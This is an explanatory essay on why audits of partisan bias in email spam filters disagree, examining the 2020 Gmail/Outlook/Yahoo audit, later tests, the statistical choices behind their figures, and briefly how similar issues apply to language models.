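# Why audits of algorithmic political bias disagree, and what that means for language models

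## What is an audit of political bias, and how does a spam filter decide?

Spam filters, search engines and chatbots shape what political material reaches people, and the companies that run them publish little about how they work. Researchers therefore use audits to test from outside whether a system favours one party. In an audit, they feed the system inputs, record what it does with them, and compare the results for the two sides.

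The best-known audit of email dates from the 2020 US election. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, found that Google's Gmail sent a far larger share of Republican than of Democratic campaign mail to the spam folder, while Outlook and Yahoo did the reverse. People still disagree about whether any of the three services was biased. The Republican National Committee (RNC) filed a complaint about the Gmail result with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, and later sued Google. The commissioners rejected the complaint 6–0, according to the public case file, *MUR #7991*. Two years later, the chairman of another federal agency revived the charge.

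The dispute continued in August 2026, when Google announced a program that lets political senders verify their identity. In Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail’s Spam Filters* (2026), the Republican fundraiser Mike Hahn spoke of years of "censorship from Big Tech". Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising platform, replied that Republicans had "historically been far worse offenders" in sending unsolicited mail.

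### What an audit can and cannot see

To audit a mail service, researchers open test accounts to stand in for real users and sign them up to campaign mailing lists. A party's spam rate is the share of its delivered emails that land in the spam folder, and the gap is the difference between the two parties' spam rates. The researchers can see each email's text, technical header, arrival time and folder.

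Auditors cannot see the filter itself, and Iqbal and colleagues note that none of the three services had disclosed which features of an email its filter uses. According to the FEC (2023), the researchers also acknowledged that they did not know how many emails each campaign sent, how long it had been active, or how many other users had marked a given email as spam. A mail service can observe all of this in its own traffic, but an auditor with a few dozen accounts has to guess.

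Test accounts may also not resemble those of ordinary users. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that had earlier tested how Gmail sorts political mail among its inbox tabs, warned that its findings came from watching a single test address for four months. Using more accounts would reduce the effect of chance, but a new account that subscribes to hundreds of candidates from both parties would still be unusual.

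### Gap, cause and intent

People in this dispute tend to confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that there is a gap, meaning a difference in the counts, which counting can establish. The second is that politics causes the gap, meaning the filter would have treated the same mail differently if it had come from the other party. Showing this requires a comparison in which only politics differs. The third is that someone at the company intended the gap. Showing this requires documents, testimony or a look at the design, none of which an outside audit collects.

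Suppose a spam filter's only rule is to send all of a sender's mail to spam if more than 3 in 1,000 recipients complain about that sender. Two parties each have 100 campaigns, and every campaign sends the same amount of mail. If 60 of one party's campaigns and 10 of the other's exceed that complaint rate, the shares of the two parties' mail sent to spam differ by 50 percentage points, even though party is not part of the rule and nobody intended the result. People could still argue about whether politics caused the gap, since recipients may have complained because they disliked the party rather than because of anything in the emails.

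Results can also differ widely between candidates seeking the same party's nomination. In The Markup's test, Gmail put 63 percent of Democratic candidate Pete Buttigieg's emails in the primary inbox, but put more than 90 percent of those from his rivals Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar in the promotions tab. The test used only one email address, so it is weak evidence about Gmail in general, but it shows that something other than party can make campaigns' results differ.

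Iqbal and colleagues describe the ideal test of cause, which they had no way to arrange: candidates of both parties would send the same set of emails, and the researchers would compare which ones the filter marked as spam. Because the senders would still have different histories, a remaining gap would show that the filter responds to the sender, but not whether it responds to the sender's politics or record. The researchers thought that political affiliation "appears to play some role", allowed that the filters might have learned from voters who mark campaign mail as spam, and saw "no reason to believe that there were deliberate attempts" to sway anyone.

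In its complaint, the RNC inferred intent from the gap more quickly. As quoted in Google's reply (Google, 2022), it considered only two explanations: either Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors', or Google was putting "its thumb on the scale". This leaves out the senders' conduct and recipients' spam complaints, so the argument as it stands does not establish intent.

The FEC based its decision on Google's purpose. The law forbids a corporation to give a candidate anything of value in order to influence a federal election, and the commission has long held that ordinary commercial activity falls outside that ban even when a candidate benefits. In a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP’s Whiny Complaint About Google*, the commission found that even if the study had proved a gap, this would not settle the matter. It found Google's account of a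 commercial and politically neutral filter credible. But it did so before any investigation, relying on the parties' written submissions, so its decision is weak evidence about how the filter works and no evidence that the gap was absent.

We learn even less from the lawsuit. According to the summary by the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that heard the case, the RNC alleged that Google diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The judges upheld the dismissal of the suit and held that Google is not a "common carrier" under California law, a status that airlines and taxi services have, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). The court ruled on what Google owes to senders and did not determine where the emails went or why.

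In August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, wrote to Google's parent company. *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025) cited press reports which in his view suggested that the company runs Gmail in a way "designed to have partisan effects". The word "designed" makes a claim about intent. Ferguson supports it by citing reports that Gmail filters the two parties' emails differently, and by noting that Google's staff had made their political preferences plain in the past. Those preferences may bear on motive, but they hardly show what anyone built into a filter.

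### Campaign mail and the two donation platforms

Much of the mail at issue asks for money. MPR News' *‘Action required,’ ‘Leadership chose, YOU’* (2026) describes urgent appeals for small donations, with subject lines such as "Please read before deleting". These appeals go to people who have signed up for a candidate's updates, visited a campaign website or given to a cause, and some come from candidates the recipient has never supported.

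Many of these appeals raise money through two platforms, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. According to Krebs on Security (2025), a computer security news site, the Trump campaign, the RNC and the party's House and Senate campaign committees back WinRed. In WinRed's *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*, chief executive Ryan Lyk says that about 7,000 campaigns use the platform and that a single committee handles the payments for all its federal candidates.

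Lyk presents this concentration as a protection, since a technology company cannot act against one campaign without taking on the rest. But it also creates a shared risk, because if thousands of campaigns link to the same website in their emails, a filter that starts to treat that website as suspicious can mark down mail from all of them at once. The 2025 dispute began with such links. According to a New York Post report that Ferguson cites, Google's support staff acknowledged that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed as suspicious. The 2020 audit had instead measured the mail that candidates sent to their own subscribers.

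### How Gmail sorts a bulk email

Google told the FEC that more than 1.5 billion people use Gmail each month and that roughly half of all email traffic is unwanted, so some filtering is unavoidable. Iqbal and colleagues point out that academic definitions of spam usually require the mail to be unsolicited. Google's definition is broader and covers any mail the user does not want, so an email from a list that someone joined can count as spam.

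In *Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, Google product manager Kumaran (2022) briefly describes four signals that the filter combines using machine learning: the characteristics of the sending server's numerical (IP) address, the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @), whether bulk senders are authenticated, and what users do. Google's advice to senders is much more detailed, and an imagined campaign that emails 200,000 Gmail users in a day helps to illustrate it.

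**Authentication.** Anyone can type a false name into the "From" line, so Gmail first needs to establish who sent the message. Google's *Email sender guidelines* describe three checks. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. DKIM is a digital signature that lets the receiving server confirm that the domain's owner sent the message. DMARC tells the server what the owner wants done with mail that fails, and requires the authenticated domain to match the one in the "From" line. Since February 2024, Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and the imaginary campaign sends forty times that many. Mail that fails may bounce or go to spam. These requirements came after the 2020 election, but authentication was already among the signals in 2022, when Google objected that the study had not examined it. Passing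 the checks shows only who sent a message, and spammers can pass them too.

Once Gmail has identified the sender, it considers the sender's reputation, a score that mail services and blocklists assign based on past conduct. Both the domain and the server's address have reputations, so when several senders share a server, the behaviour of any one of them affects the rest. Google warns that suddenly doubling the usual volume of mail may slow delivery or lower the sender's reputation, which is a problem for a campaign that wants to send more in the last week before a vote.

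**Outside blocklists.** Independent organisations publish lists of domains and server addresses they have linked to spam, and Google tells senders that mail from a listed address is more likely to go to the spam folder. One of these organisations, the Dutch-run SURBL, had listed WinRed domains. *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, a trade commentary from emailexpert that takes SURBL's side, says that Gmail used SURBL's data for years and that a Google spokesman announced in September 2025 that it had stopped. WinRed, which considers the blocklists biased and foreign, reports the same change as a victory.

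Blocklist operators catch careless senders with spam traps, which are email addresses that never signed up for anything. Mail to a trap suggests that the sender bought a list or harvested addresses from the web. Atro Tossavainen, whose Estonian company Koli-Lõks runs traps, explained in a LinkedIn post quoted by Krebs on Security that many traps are on repurposed old domains. Mail to those traps might also come from a list that nobody has cleaned for years. In either case, the sender's address list triggers the trap, not the content of the message.

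**Content and links.** The guidelines also cover the text of an email, which is not among Kumaran's four signals. Under the guidelines, senders should not put "Re:" in the subject line of an email that is not a reply, use formatting to hide text, disguise where a link leads, or use "URGENT" or "Last Chance" as the sender's displayed name. Fundraising appeals in the style that MPR News describes come close to some of these practices.

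**Complaints from all users.** Google tells Gmail users that marking a message as spam helps the service to mark similar messages automatically. One person's click can therefore affect another person's inbox. A sender's complaint rate is the share of its emails that recipients mark as spam. (Google calls this the "spam rate", but here that term means the share of mail in the spam folder.) Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* asks senders to stay below 0.1 percent and never to reach 0.3 percent, which for the imaginary campaign means 200 and 600 complaints. Delivery suffers above 0.1 percent and gets worse from 0.3 percent. A sender above 0.3 percent cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

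The 2026 verification scheme also uses the 0.3 percent limit, measured over 14 days. Campaigns & Elections describes the scheme as a way past the filter. But *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026) says that it neither bypasses the filter nor guarantees a place in the inbox. Cocito was writing for NGP VAN, whose software Democratic campaigns use to send mail.

Google ranks a recipient's own actions among the most important factors in Gmail's spam filtering. If a user moves one message to spam, Gmail will generally send later mail from that sender to that user's spam folder. If the user adds the sender to a contact list, later mail will generally reach the inbox unless it carries malware. A new test account has no such history, so an audit that leaves its accounts untouched measures how Gmail treats a user it knows almost nothing about.

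Google does not disclose how much weight Gmail's spam filter gives each signal, and it has a fair reason, since a full account would also help spammers. It does report that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure doesn't measure how often Gmail blocks wanted mail by mistake, which is what campaigns complain about.

### Language models and the four causes of disagreement

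A similar dispute has arisen over language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well. In preference training, people or other models then judge which of several answers is better, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Each prediction depends on all the words before it, so a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. The same question can also get different answers, because the program usually picks among likely words partly at random.

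Audits of spam filters and of language models disagree for four reasons. Researchers sample different senders, accounts and months when they audit filters, and different questions and models when they audit language models. They also use different baselines, which are the standards they use to judge whether a result is biased. Both kinds of system can change in response to their users, so an audit may measure the users' behavior as well as the system's. Finally, people who ask for neutrality do not all mean the same thing by it.

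## What did tests of partisan email filtering find, and what did they sample?

Four published tests have measured how email services treat the two parties' messages. They differ in the accounts, candidates, months and folders they sampled, and these choices explain much of their disagreement. The largest, which Republicans took to the FEC, is the 2020 audit by Iqbal and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University.

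### The 2020 audit

The researchers opened 102 new test accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The main test used 66 of them, 22 on each service, in which nobody opened, moved or marked any messages. The other 36 were for an experiment on user actions. Across all the accounts, the researchers used names common in different ethnic groups and varied the age and gender in case the services treated some users differently, but none of this changed where the mail went.

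Each account signed up for mail from 236 campaigns: those of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 78 Senate candidates (44 Democrats and 34 Republicans) and 156 House candidates (81 Democrats and 75 Republicans). The researchers began with the campaign websites of all Senate and House candidates. They dropped candidates who had only a government website, since the rules forbid those sites to send campaign mail. They also dropped sites whose sign-up form contained a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated programs, because a script filled in most of the forms. They then evened up the numbers in states where both parties still had candidates. A small imbalance remained because they kept 11 states where they had found usable sites for only one party.

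A CAPTCHA also stops outsiders from signing up strangers in bulk, so a campaign that uses one probably has a cleaner mailing list. By excluding these campaigns, the researchers may have lost some of the more careful senders. They do not report how many of the excluded campaigns belonged to each party.

Between 1 July and 30 November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 emails. The researchers calculated each party's spam rate in each untouched account and averaged the rates for each service. Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican emails and 8.2 percent of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook sent most emails from both parties to spam, 75.4 percent of Republican and 95.8 percent of Democratic ones. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

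Results hardly varied among the 22 accounts on each service, so one odd account cannot explain them. But the accounts had joined the same lists and must mostly have received copies of the same messages, about 3,100 per account, so the sample is effectively smaller than the total number of emails. More accounts would have added little, because the result depends far more on which campaigns the researchers signed up for and how many of those campaigns sent email.

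The measured gap also depends on when the emails were sampled. Gmail's Republican spam rate rose as the election approached, while its Democratic rate stayed below 15 percent, so a test that stopped in August would probably have found a smaller gap at Gmail. In weeks when a party sent more mail, Gmail tended to put a larger share of that party's mail in spam. The correlation was about 0.45 for each party, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Outlook showed almost no such pattern. Busy weeks also count for more in the five-month average because they supplied more of the emails.

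### Percentage points, ratios and inbox rates

People have reported the Gmail result as 50, 59 and 820 percent. Some of the variation is spin, but some comes from different ways of comparing the two spam rates. Subtracting the Democratic rate from the Republican rate gives a gap of 59.4 percentage points (the paper prints 59.3, presumably from unrounded figures). Dividing the Republican rate by the Democratic rate gives a ratio of 8.2, so the Republican rate was 724 percent higher.

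The RNC and the party's Senate and House campaign committees, the NRSC and NRCC, wrote in their joint complaint, *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), that Gmail marked Republican emails as spam at "more than an 820% higher rate". They mistook a ratio for an increase, since a rate 820 percent higher would be 9.2 times as large, not 8.2 times. In the same passage they gave Outlook's gap as a relative increase (27 percent) and Yahoo's in percentage points (14), so the three services cannot be compared. Yahoo's relative increase must exceed 16 percent, whatever the two rates were. If they were 50.0 and 35.8 percent, it would be 40 percent.

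The audit covered only candidates' emails, but the committees also thought it reasonable to infer that mail from party committees fared the same way. That inference needed testing because a committee sends from its own domain and has its own reputation as a sender.

Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) makes the opposite mistake. It describes Gmail as "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam, when the rate was eight times as high as for Democratic email. Iqbal and colleagues invited the confusion by writing in their summary that Gmail marked "59.3% more emails" from the right. A Washington Post report, quoted on Election Law Blog, gave the rates as 77 and 10 percent. Those figures match the upper limits in the paper's introduction ("up to 77.2%"), not the averages.

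Krebs on Security erred in the other direction when it called the study "debunked" and attributed it to "political consultants". The researchers work in a university computer science department. According to Axios, Google mainly objected that they had not properly accounted for users' past actions. That objection challenges the study's explanation of its counts but not the counts themselves.

Which service looks worse depends on the measure. Campaigns care about the mail that gets through, and Outlook looks worse than Gmail when the parties' inbox rates are compared as a ratio. At Gmail, 91.8 percent of Democratic emails and 32.4 percent of Republican emails stayed out of the spam folder, so a Democratic email was 2.8 times as likely to reach the inbox. At Outlook, the figures were 4.2 percent for Democrats and 24.6 percent for Republicans, so a Republican email was 5.9 times as likely to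 get through.

| Measure, from the 2020 audit | Gmail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Party with the higher spam rate | Republicans | Democrats |
| Gap in spam rates | 59.4 points | 20.4 points |
| Ratio of spam rates | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Ratio of inbox rates | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Odds ratio | 23 | 7 |

If a campaign in each party sent 1,000 emails to users of each service, Gmail would let through 918 from the Democrat and 324 from the Republican, a difference of 594. Outlook would let through 42 from the Democrat and 246 from the Republican, a difference of 204. The gap in emails is larger on Gmail, but the relative gap is larger on Outlook, where the Democrat gets through about a sixth as many emails as the Republican. On Gmail, the Republican gets through about a third as many as the Democrat. Campaigns complaining about lost contact with voters should therefore use the difference, while those complaining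 about relative disadvantage should use the inbox ratio.

Statisticians often use an odds ratio because it comes out the same whether one starts from spam or from the inbox. The odds of landing in spam are the share of emails in spam divided by the share in the inbox, and the odds ratio compares those odds for the two parties. By this measure, Gmail was the more lopsided service. But an odds ratio of 23 means little to most readers, who would learn more from seeing both parties' rates than from any single figure.

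### Three other tests

A complaint from several advocacy groups, most of them progressive, prompted The Markup's test. In early 2018 the groups noticed that fewer of their Gmail subscribers were opening their mail, and they suspected that the cause was the promotions tab, where Gmail puts marketing email. The Markup signed up one new Gmail account for mail from 231 campaigns, officials, think tanks and advocacy groups, and 171 of them sent some. Between 16 October 2019 and 12 February 2020 the account received 5,134 of their emails, more than the average account in the 2020 audit. Gmail put 11 percent in the primary tab, 50 percent in promotions and 40 percent in spam.

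In a statement that The Markup quoted in a later article, Google said that calls to action, newsletters and offers may all go to promotions, whoever sends them. Iqbal and colleagues divided mail only into inbox and spam, so their audit seems to have counted an email in the promotions tab as a success, whereas the advocacy groups saw that placement as the whole problem.

The Markup compared kinds of senders rather than parties, but its table of presidential candidates allows a rough party count. Gmail sent to spam 299 of the 1,336 emails from 13 Democrats (22 percent) and 156 of the 194 emails from two Republicans, Bill Weld and Joe Walsh (80 percent). The 58-point gap is nearly the same as the one in the 2020 audit, but the resemblance means little. Both Republicans were challenging Trump for the nomination, and Trump's campaign sent the account nothing, although The Markup had signed up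 on its website. Results also varied widely among the Democrats, with 80 percent of Beto O'Rourke's emails and 65 percent of Kamala Harris's going to spam, compared with under 2 percent of Bernie Sanders's.

The gap shrinks to less than 6 points if we count only emails that reached the primary tab, because Gmail put few emails from either party there. It let in 95 of the Democrats' emails (7 percent) and 3 of the Republicans' (under 2 percent). Pete Buttigieg and Andrew Yang sent 59 of the 95.

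A more useful comparison in the same data is between official and campaign emails from the same politicians. The Markup had subscribed to both lists for House members from closely contested districts. Gmail put 45 percent of the official emails in the primary tab and less than 1 percent of the campaign emails. The match is imperfect because not every member wrote from both addresses, but a difference that large suggests that Gmail treats a politician's mail very differently depending on what kind it is and where it comes from. The 2020 audit excluded official mail.

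A writer at Input, a technology site, called the data from The Markup's test "fundamentally flawed" at the time because of how The Markup had set up the account. This is a fair reason not to apply the percentages to ordinary users, but it doesn't explain why, within one account that nobody touched, Gmail let Buttigieg's emails into the primary inbox and kept Elizabeth Warren's out. *Political e-mail placement or, you're not special* (2020), an email specialist's post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, instead disputes that the results were surprising. It argues that every sender believes its own mail is extremely important, and that political and non-profit senders are especially prone to think the usual rules don't apply to them.

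Four years later EmailTooltester, a website that advises businesses on email marketing, tested a wider range of services. In *US Email Politics*, Phillips and Brandl (2024) opened four accounts on each of seven services and signed up for the newsletters of all 2024 candidates who had one, including 118 Republicans and 58 Democrats. They collected 4,161 emails in about a month from 1 March 2024, and reported that 16.2 percent of Republican emails and 12.5 percent of Democratic emails went to spam.

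Both figures are slightly too high because Phillips and Brandl divided the number of emails marked as spam by the number that reached the inbox instead of by the total. Their counts are 128 of 917 Republican emails and 340 of 3,056 Democratic ones, or 14.0 and 11.1 percent. The true gap is 2.8 points. The bottom row of their table of services has the same wrong totals, so the other entries are probably somewhat too high as well, though the error cannot change which party has the higher spam rate.

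In that table, Gmail again had a higher spam rate for Republicans (10.6 percent versus 4.7), and Outlook again had a higher rate for Democrats (39.6 percent versus 24.1). Yahoo's gap had reversed since 2020, with rates of 22.3 percent for Republicans and 6.3 percent for Democrats. Proton, a smaller service, had the largest gap against Democrats, and AOL had the largest against Republicans. The average was only 131 Republican emails per service, so a few campaigns could have produced any of these gaps, and the Yahoo reversal may reflect different senders as easily as a different filter.

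The most recent of the four tests comes from Inbox.GOP, a Republican project. It followed more than 12,000 emails over 90 days and found that 64 percent of Democratic emails and 46 percent of Republican emails reached the Gmail inbox, according to *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement*, a March 2026 article in the conservative outlet Townhall. The gap widened to nearly 30 points in the last week. The project's test accounts open and click on every email from both parties to show that the mail is wanted.

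Townhall treats all the Republican mail outside the inbox as spam. It does not give the number of accounts, list the senders, or say whether an email in the promotions tab counted as reaching the inbox. That last omission could matter a great deal, because half the mail in The Markup's test went to promotions. If one party's campaigns write more like marketers, an 18-point gap could consist partly of mail that Iqbal and colleagues would have counted as delivered. The project also has an obvious interest in the result, which is a good reason to ask for its data but hardly justifies dismissing a finding in the same direction as a university's.

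| Test | Period | Accounts | Gmail result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup | October 2019 to February 2020 | 1, untouched | In spam: Republicans 80%, Democrats 22% (presidential candidates only) |
| Iqbal and colleagues | July to November 2020 | 22 on Gmail, untouched | In spam: Republicans 67.6%, Democrats 8.2% |
| Phillips and Brandl | March 2024 | 4 on Gmail | In spam, as published: Republicans 10.6%, Democrats 4.7% |
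| Inbox.GOP | 90 days, published March 2026 | Number not given; they open and click everything | Outside the inbox: Republicans 54%, Democrats 36% |

In all four tests, Gmail treated Republican mail worse. The two earliest sampled very different sets of Republicans and the two latest have other weaknesses, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced the same direction each time. The gap ranges from about 6 points to about 59, so quoting one of these figures as Gmail's bias requires stating whose mail it describes.

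### Counting emails or counting senders

Some campaigns send far more email than others, so a party's spam rate can depend mainly on one campaign. Suppose two parties have five campaigns each. In Party A, four campaigns each send 100 emails, 20 of which go to spam. The fifth sends 1,600 emails, 1,440 of which go to spam. In Party B, each campaign sends 100 emails, 40 of which go to spam.

| Invented example | Party A | Party B |
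|---|---|---|
| Emails in spam | 1,520 of 2,000 | 200 of 500 |
| Spam rate, each email counting once | 76% | 40% |
| Average spam rate, each campaign counting once | 34% | 40% |

With the same filtering decisions, Party A does far worse if each email counts once, but slightly better if each campaign counts once.

Something similar happened in the 2024 test. Biden's campaign sent 1,405 of the 3,056 Democratic emails that Phillips and Brandl collected, and only 73 of these went to spam. Without Biden, the Democratic spam rate rises from 11.1 to 16.2 percent (267 of 1,651), which is above the Republican rate of 14.0 percent and reverses the headline finding. Trump supplied just 30 emails, of which 12 went to spam. Republican mail thus fared worse in March 2024 largely because Biden's campaign sent a great deal of mail and services let most of it through. Phillips and Brandl do not break Biden's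 emails down by service, so the Gmail gap in their table may have the same cause.

Weighting doesn't always matter this much. In The Markup's presidential table, spam rates averaged by candidate are 24 percent for Democrats and 81 percent for Republicans, close to the rates by email. Its general results do change when counted by sender. Only 11 percent of emails reached the primary tab, but 58 percent of the senders with at least two emails had at least one reach it.

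Iqbal and colleagues counted each email once, so heavy senders had more influence on their results. Gmail marked as spam almost all the Republican emails about Lindsey Graham, who was defending a Senate seat in South Carolina that year, and almost all those about the state itself. One expensive race may therefore have added noticeably to the party's total. The researchers say in their preprint that they analyze individual Senate and House candidates, but the preprint contains no such analysis. They did publish the emails they collected, so anyone could use them to check whether the typical Republican campaign fared as badly as the typical Republican email.

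The two ways of counting measure different things, and neither is the correct one. The rate by email describes what would happen to someone who subscribed to every campaign. The rate by campaign describes how a typical candidate fares, but it gives a House candidate who sent two emails as much weight as a presidential nominee with millions of subscribers. To measure what voters as a whole miss, an auditor would have to weight each campaign by the number of people it emails, which only campaigns and mail services know.

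### Accounts, dates and other outcomes

Critics of the earlier tests complained that no real user leaves every message unopened. Inbox.GOP addressed this by using accounts that opened messages and clicked on appeals from both parties. That change probably does not explain why it found a much smaller gap than the one in 2020, since Iqbal and colleagues found that reading every email barely changed Gmail's spam rates. The accounts are also artificial, because a person who eagerly clicks on appeals from both parties is about as rare as one who ignores them all.

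The gap between the parties was smaller in the Inbox.GOP test than in 2020, mainly because Democrats did worse. In 2020 Gmail hid 8.2 percent of Democratic mail from untouched accounts. In the Inbox.GOP test, 36 percent of Democratic mail failed to reach the inbox, while the share of Republican mail that failed was lower than in 2020. Between the two tests, Google introduced its 2024 rules for bulk senders and the list of campaigns changed. Inbox.GOP also included mail from at least one party committee, the NRSC, and may have counted promotions differently. With so many changes, we cannot tell from these two tests whether Gmail's filter became more or less even-handed.

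When a test runs also affects what mail it samples. Phillips and Brandl ran their test eight months before the election, when most candidates were sending very little, and the average Republican in their sample sent about eight emails in total across all 28 accounts. The Markup's account received mail from primary campaigns, some of which stopped sending when their candidate withdrew. Only Iqbal and colleagues covered the last weeks before a general election, when campaigns send the most mail and when, in their data, Gmail's gap was widest.

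Two newer pieces of evidence avoid comparing one party's usual mail with the other's. In 2025, the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to Townhall, the version with a WinRed link went to spam with a warning, and the version with an ActBlue link reached the inbox. This test isolates the effect of the link far better than any of the four tests could, but it covers only one fault in one period, and a firm with Republican clients ran it.

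Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of the universities of Iowa and Alabama, estimated missing donations instead of counting missing emails. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026), in the New York Post, reported their results for two periods in 2025. From February to April, when Outlook was filtering WinRed mail heavily, first-time donations through WinRed fell 83 percent below normal. From 30 June to 15 September, when the problem affected Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, they fell by 75 percent. Ellis and Powell estimated the loss at 142,126 donations, worth $117 million.

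Donations reflect what campaigns want more directly than spam placement does, and the researchers could count them without test accounts. But the estimate of missing donations depends on what level would have been normal, and donations also rise and fall with the news. The total works out to about $823 per missing donation, which is surprisingly high for emails that mostly ask for small amounts, so the donation count is more plausible than the dollar figure. In Barrabi's account, the estimate compares donations with WinRed's own usual level, so it measures harm to Republicans, not a gap between the parties.

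None of this evidence covers Gmail as it now works for many campaigns. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, reports that Google set 8 September 2026 as the start of its program for verified political senders. Anyone who repeats these tests will have to record which campaigns have joined, because a gap between the parties could now arise just because more of one party's campaigns signed up.

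## Did the two parties' emails differ in ways that explain the gap?

Gmail may have put more Republican mail in spam because Republican campaigns wrote emails that looked more like spam. If so, Republican and Democratic emails that resembled each other should have gone to spam at about the same rate. Iqbal and colleagues tested this on the 2020 emails in their study with propensity score matching, a statistical method for comparing groups that weren't randomly assigned.

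### How the matching worked

Hardly any two emails have the same number of words, links and images, so the researchers could not pair emails feature by feature. Propensity score matching replaces all the features with a single number, the probability that an email with those features belongs to one of the two groups:

eᵢ = Pr(Zᵢ = 1 | Xᵢ₁, Xᵢ₂, …, Xᵢₖ)

Here i is an email and the Xs are its measured features. Z is 1 if the email comes from the party that fared worse at that mail service and 0 if it comes from the other party. At Gmail, Republican emails fared worse, so a score of 0.8 means that an email with these features has an 80 percent chance of being Republican. A Republican and a Democratic email that both score 0.8 make a reasonable pair, because you can't tell from the measured features which is which.

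The researchers estimated the scores with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They then matched each Republican email with the Democratic email that had the closest score, dropping the Republican email if the two scores differed by more than a set limit, called the caliper. They first set the caliper at 0.2 times the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the caliper would be 0.05. A Republican email with a score of 0.62 could then pair with a Democratic one at 0.60, but a Republican email at 0.93 would drop out if the closest Democratic score were 0.85.

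They checked each matched set by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by a pooled standard deviation. If the result was above 0.1 or below -0.1, they narrowed the caliper and matched again. They say the individual features were also very similar, but the statistic they describe covers only the score, which the procedure is designed to equalise.

Ten of the features concern an email's form:

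- the numbers of words and sentences, and a readability score
- the numbers of words in capitals and of special characters such as "!"
- the number of times the text mentions social media platforms
- whether the subject line starts with "Re:" or "Fwd:"
- the number of images, and two counts of links

To compare the emails' content, the researchers used a list of 65 topics from an earlier study of more than 105,000 campaign emails. That study had sorted the topics into six groups: campaigns and events, political issues, voter mobilisation, explicit fundraising, courtesies such as holiday wishes, and a miscellaneous group that included petitions and surveys. Each topic had two lists of 15 typical words, and the researchers counted how often the words on each list appeared in an email.

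The researchers matched the two parties' emails once on form and once on each group of topics, which gave seven matched sets per service. At Gmail, the gap stayed above 40 percentage points in all seven. It shrank most in two sets, one matched on campaigns and events and the other on political issues. The paper gives these decreases as 17.1 and 16.2 percent, apparently meaning percentage points, which would leave gaps of about 42 and 43 points.

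We may learn little about the effect of topic even from these decreases. Gmail had sent almost all the Republican emails about the "radical left" to spam, along with the emails about Lindsey Graham and South Carolina. Few Democratic emails used those terms, so most of the Republican ones had no match and were excluded. The matched gap therefore covers only the kinds of email that both parties send. We cannot use matching to learn how Gmail would have treated a Democratic email denouncing the radical left, because Democrats wrote hardly any.

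The results are still strong evidence against the idea that the gap arose simply because Republicans used too many capitals, exclamation marks or links. They are weaker evidence about content as a whole, because the researchers never matched emails on form and topic together. For example, a fundraising email with three links could be paired with one that had twelve. The researchers also counted links without recording where the links led, which became important in 2025.

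### What the researchers left out about the senders

Iqbal and colleagues used earlier research on spam filters to choose their features. That research also pointed to attributes of the sender, but the researchers wrote that the only such information they had was the sending server's IP address, and they decided not to match on it. Four marketing firms sent more than 80 percent of the Republican emails (BlueHornet, Acoustic, Amazon SES and MailGun), and four sent more than 80 percent of the Democratic emails (Blue State Digital, NGP VAN, Amazon SES and MailGun). Since these firms are among the largest in the business, the researchers thought it "highly unlikely" that a filter would mark mail as spam just for coming from one of their servers.

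This reasoning is not convincing, because a filter can rate some of a firm's servers as less trustworthy than others without rejecting all of the firm's mail. The researchers' own figures also show that the parties used partly different firms, so leaving the server out of the analysis can mislead.

Later figures show how differently the parties' campaigns can send their email. Email Chaos Theory's *You Mapped the Maze. We Built the Exit* (2026) cites a sample of 75 federal campaigns from the Center for Campaign Innovation. Of the 35 Democratic campaigns, 34 sent their mail through NGP VAN, and 63 percent shared a single block of IP addresses. The 40 Republican campaigns used more than a dozen platforms and 25 blocks. One Republican House campaign shared its block with a ski resort, a medical equipment supplier and a Peruvian bank, so its mail could suffer if any of them sent spam.

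The newsletter promotes Campaign Nucleus, an email platform for conservative campaigns that stands to gain business if Republicans blame their current providers. It also argues that the server now matters less than the sender's domain, citing Gmail's decision in September 2025 to stop giving senders reputation reports. But Gmail withdrew the reports on both domains and IP addresses, so the decision hardly shows that domains have become more important relative to servers. The sample also covers campaigns from long after the 2020 audit.

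The researchers had more information about senders than they used. The header fields they collected include the "From" address, which contains the sender's domain, and the result of the SPF check, one of the three authentication checks. They could also have compared only the emails sent through Amazon SES and MailGun, which both parties used. Anyone can still do this with the emails they published. It would show whether the gap persists among customers of the same firms, though it would not equalise the senders' reputations.

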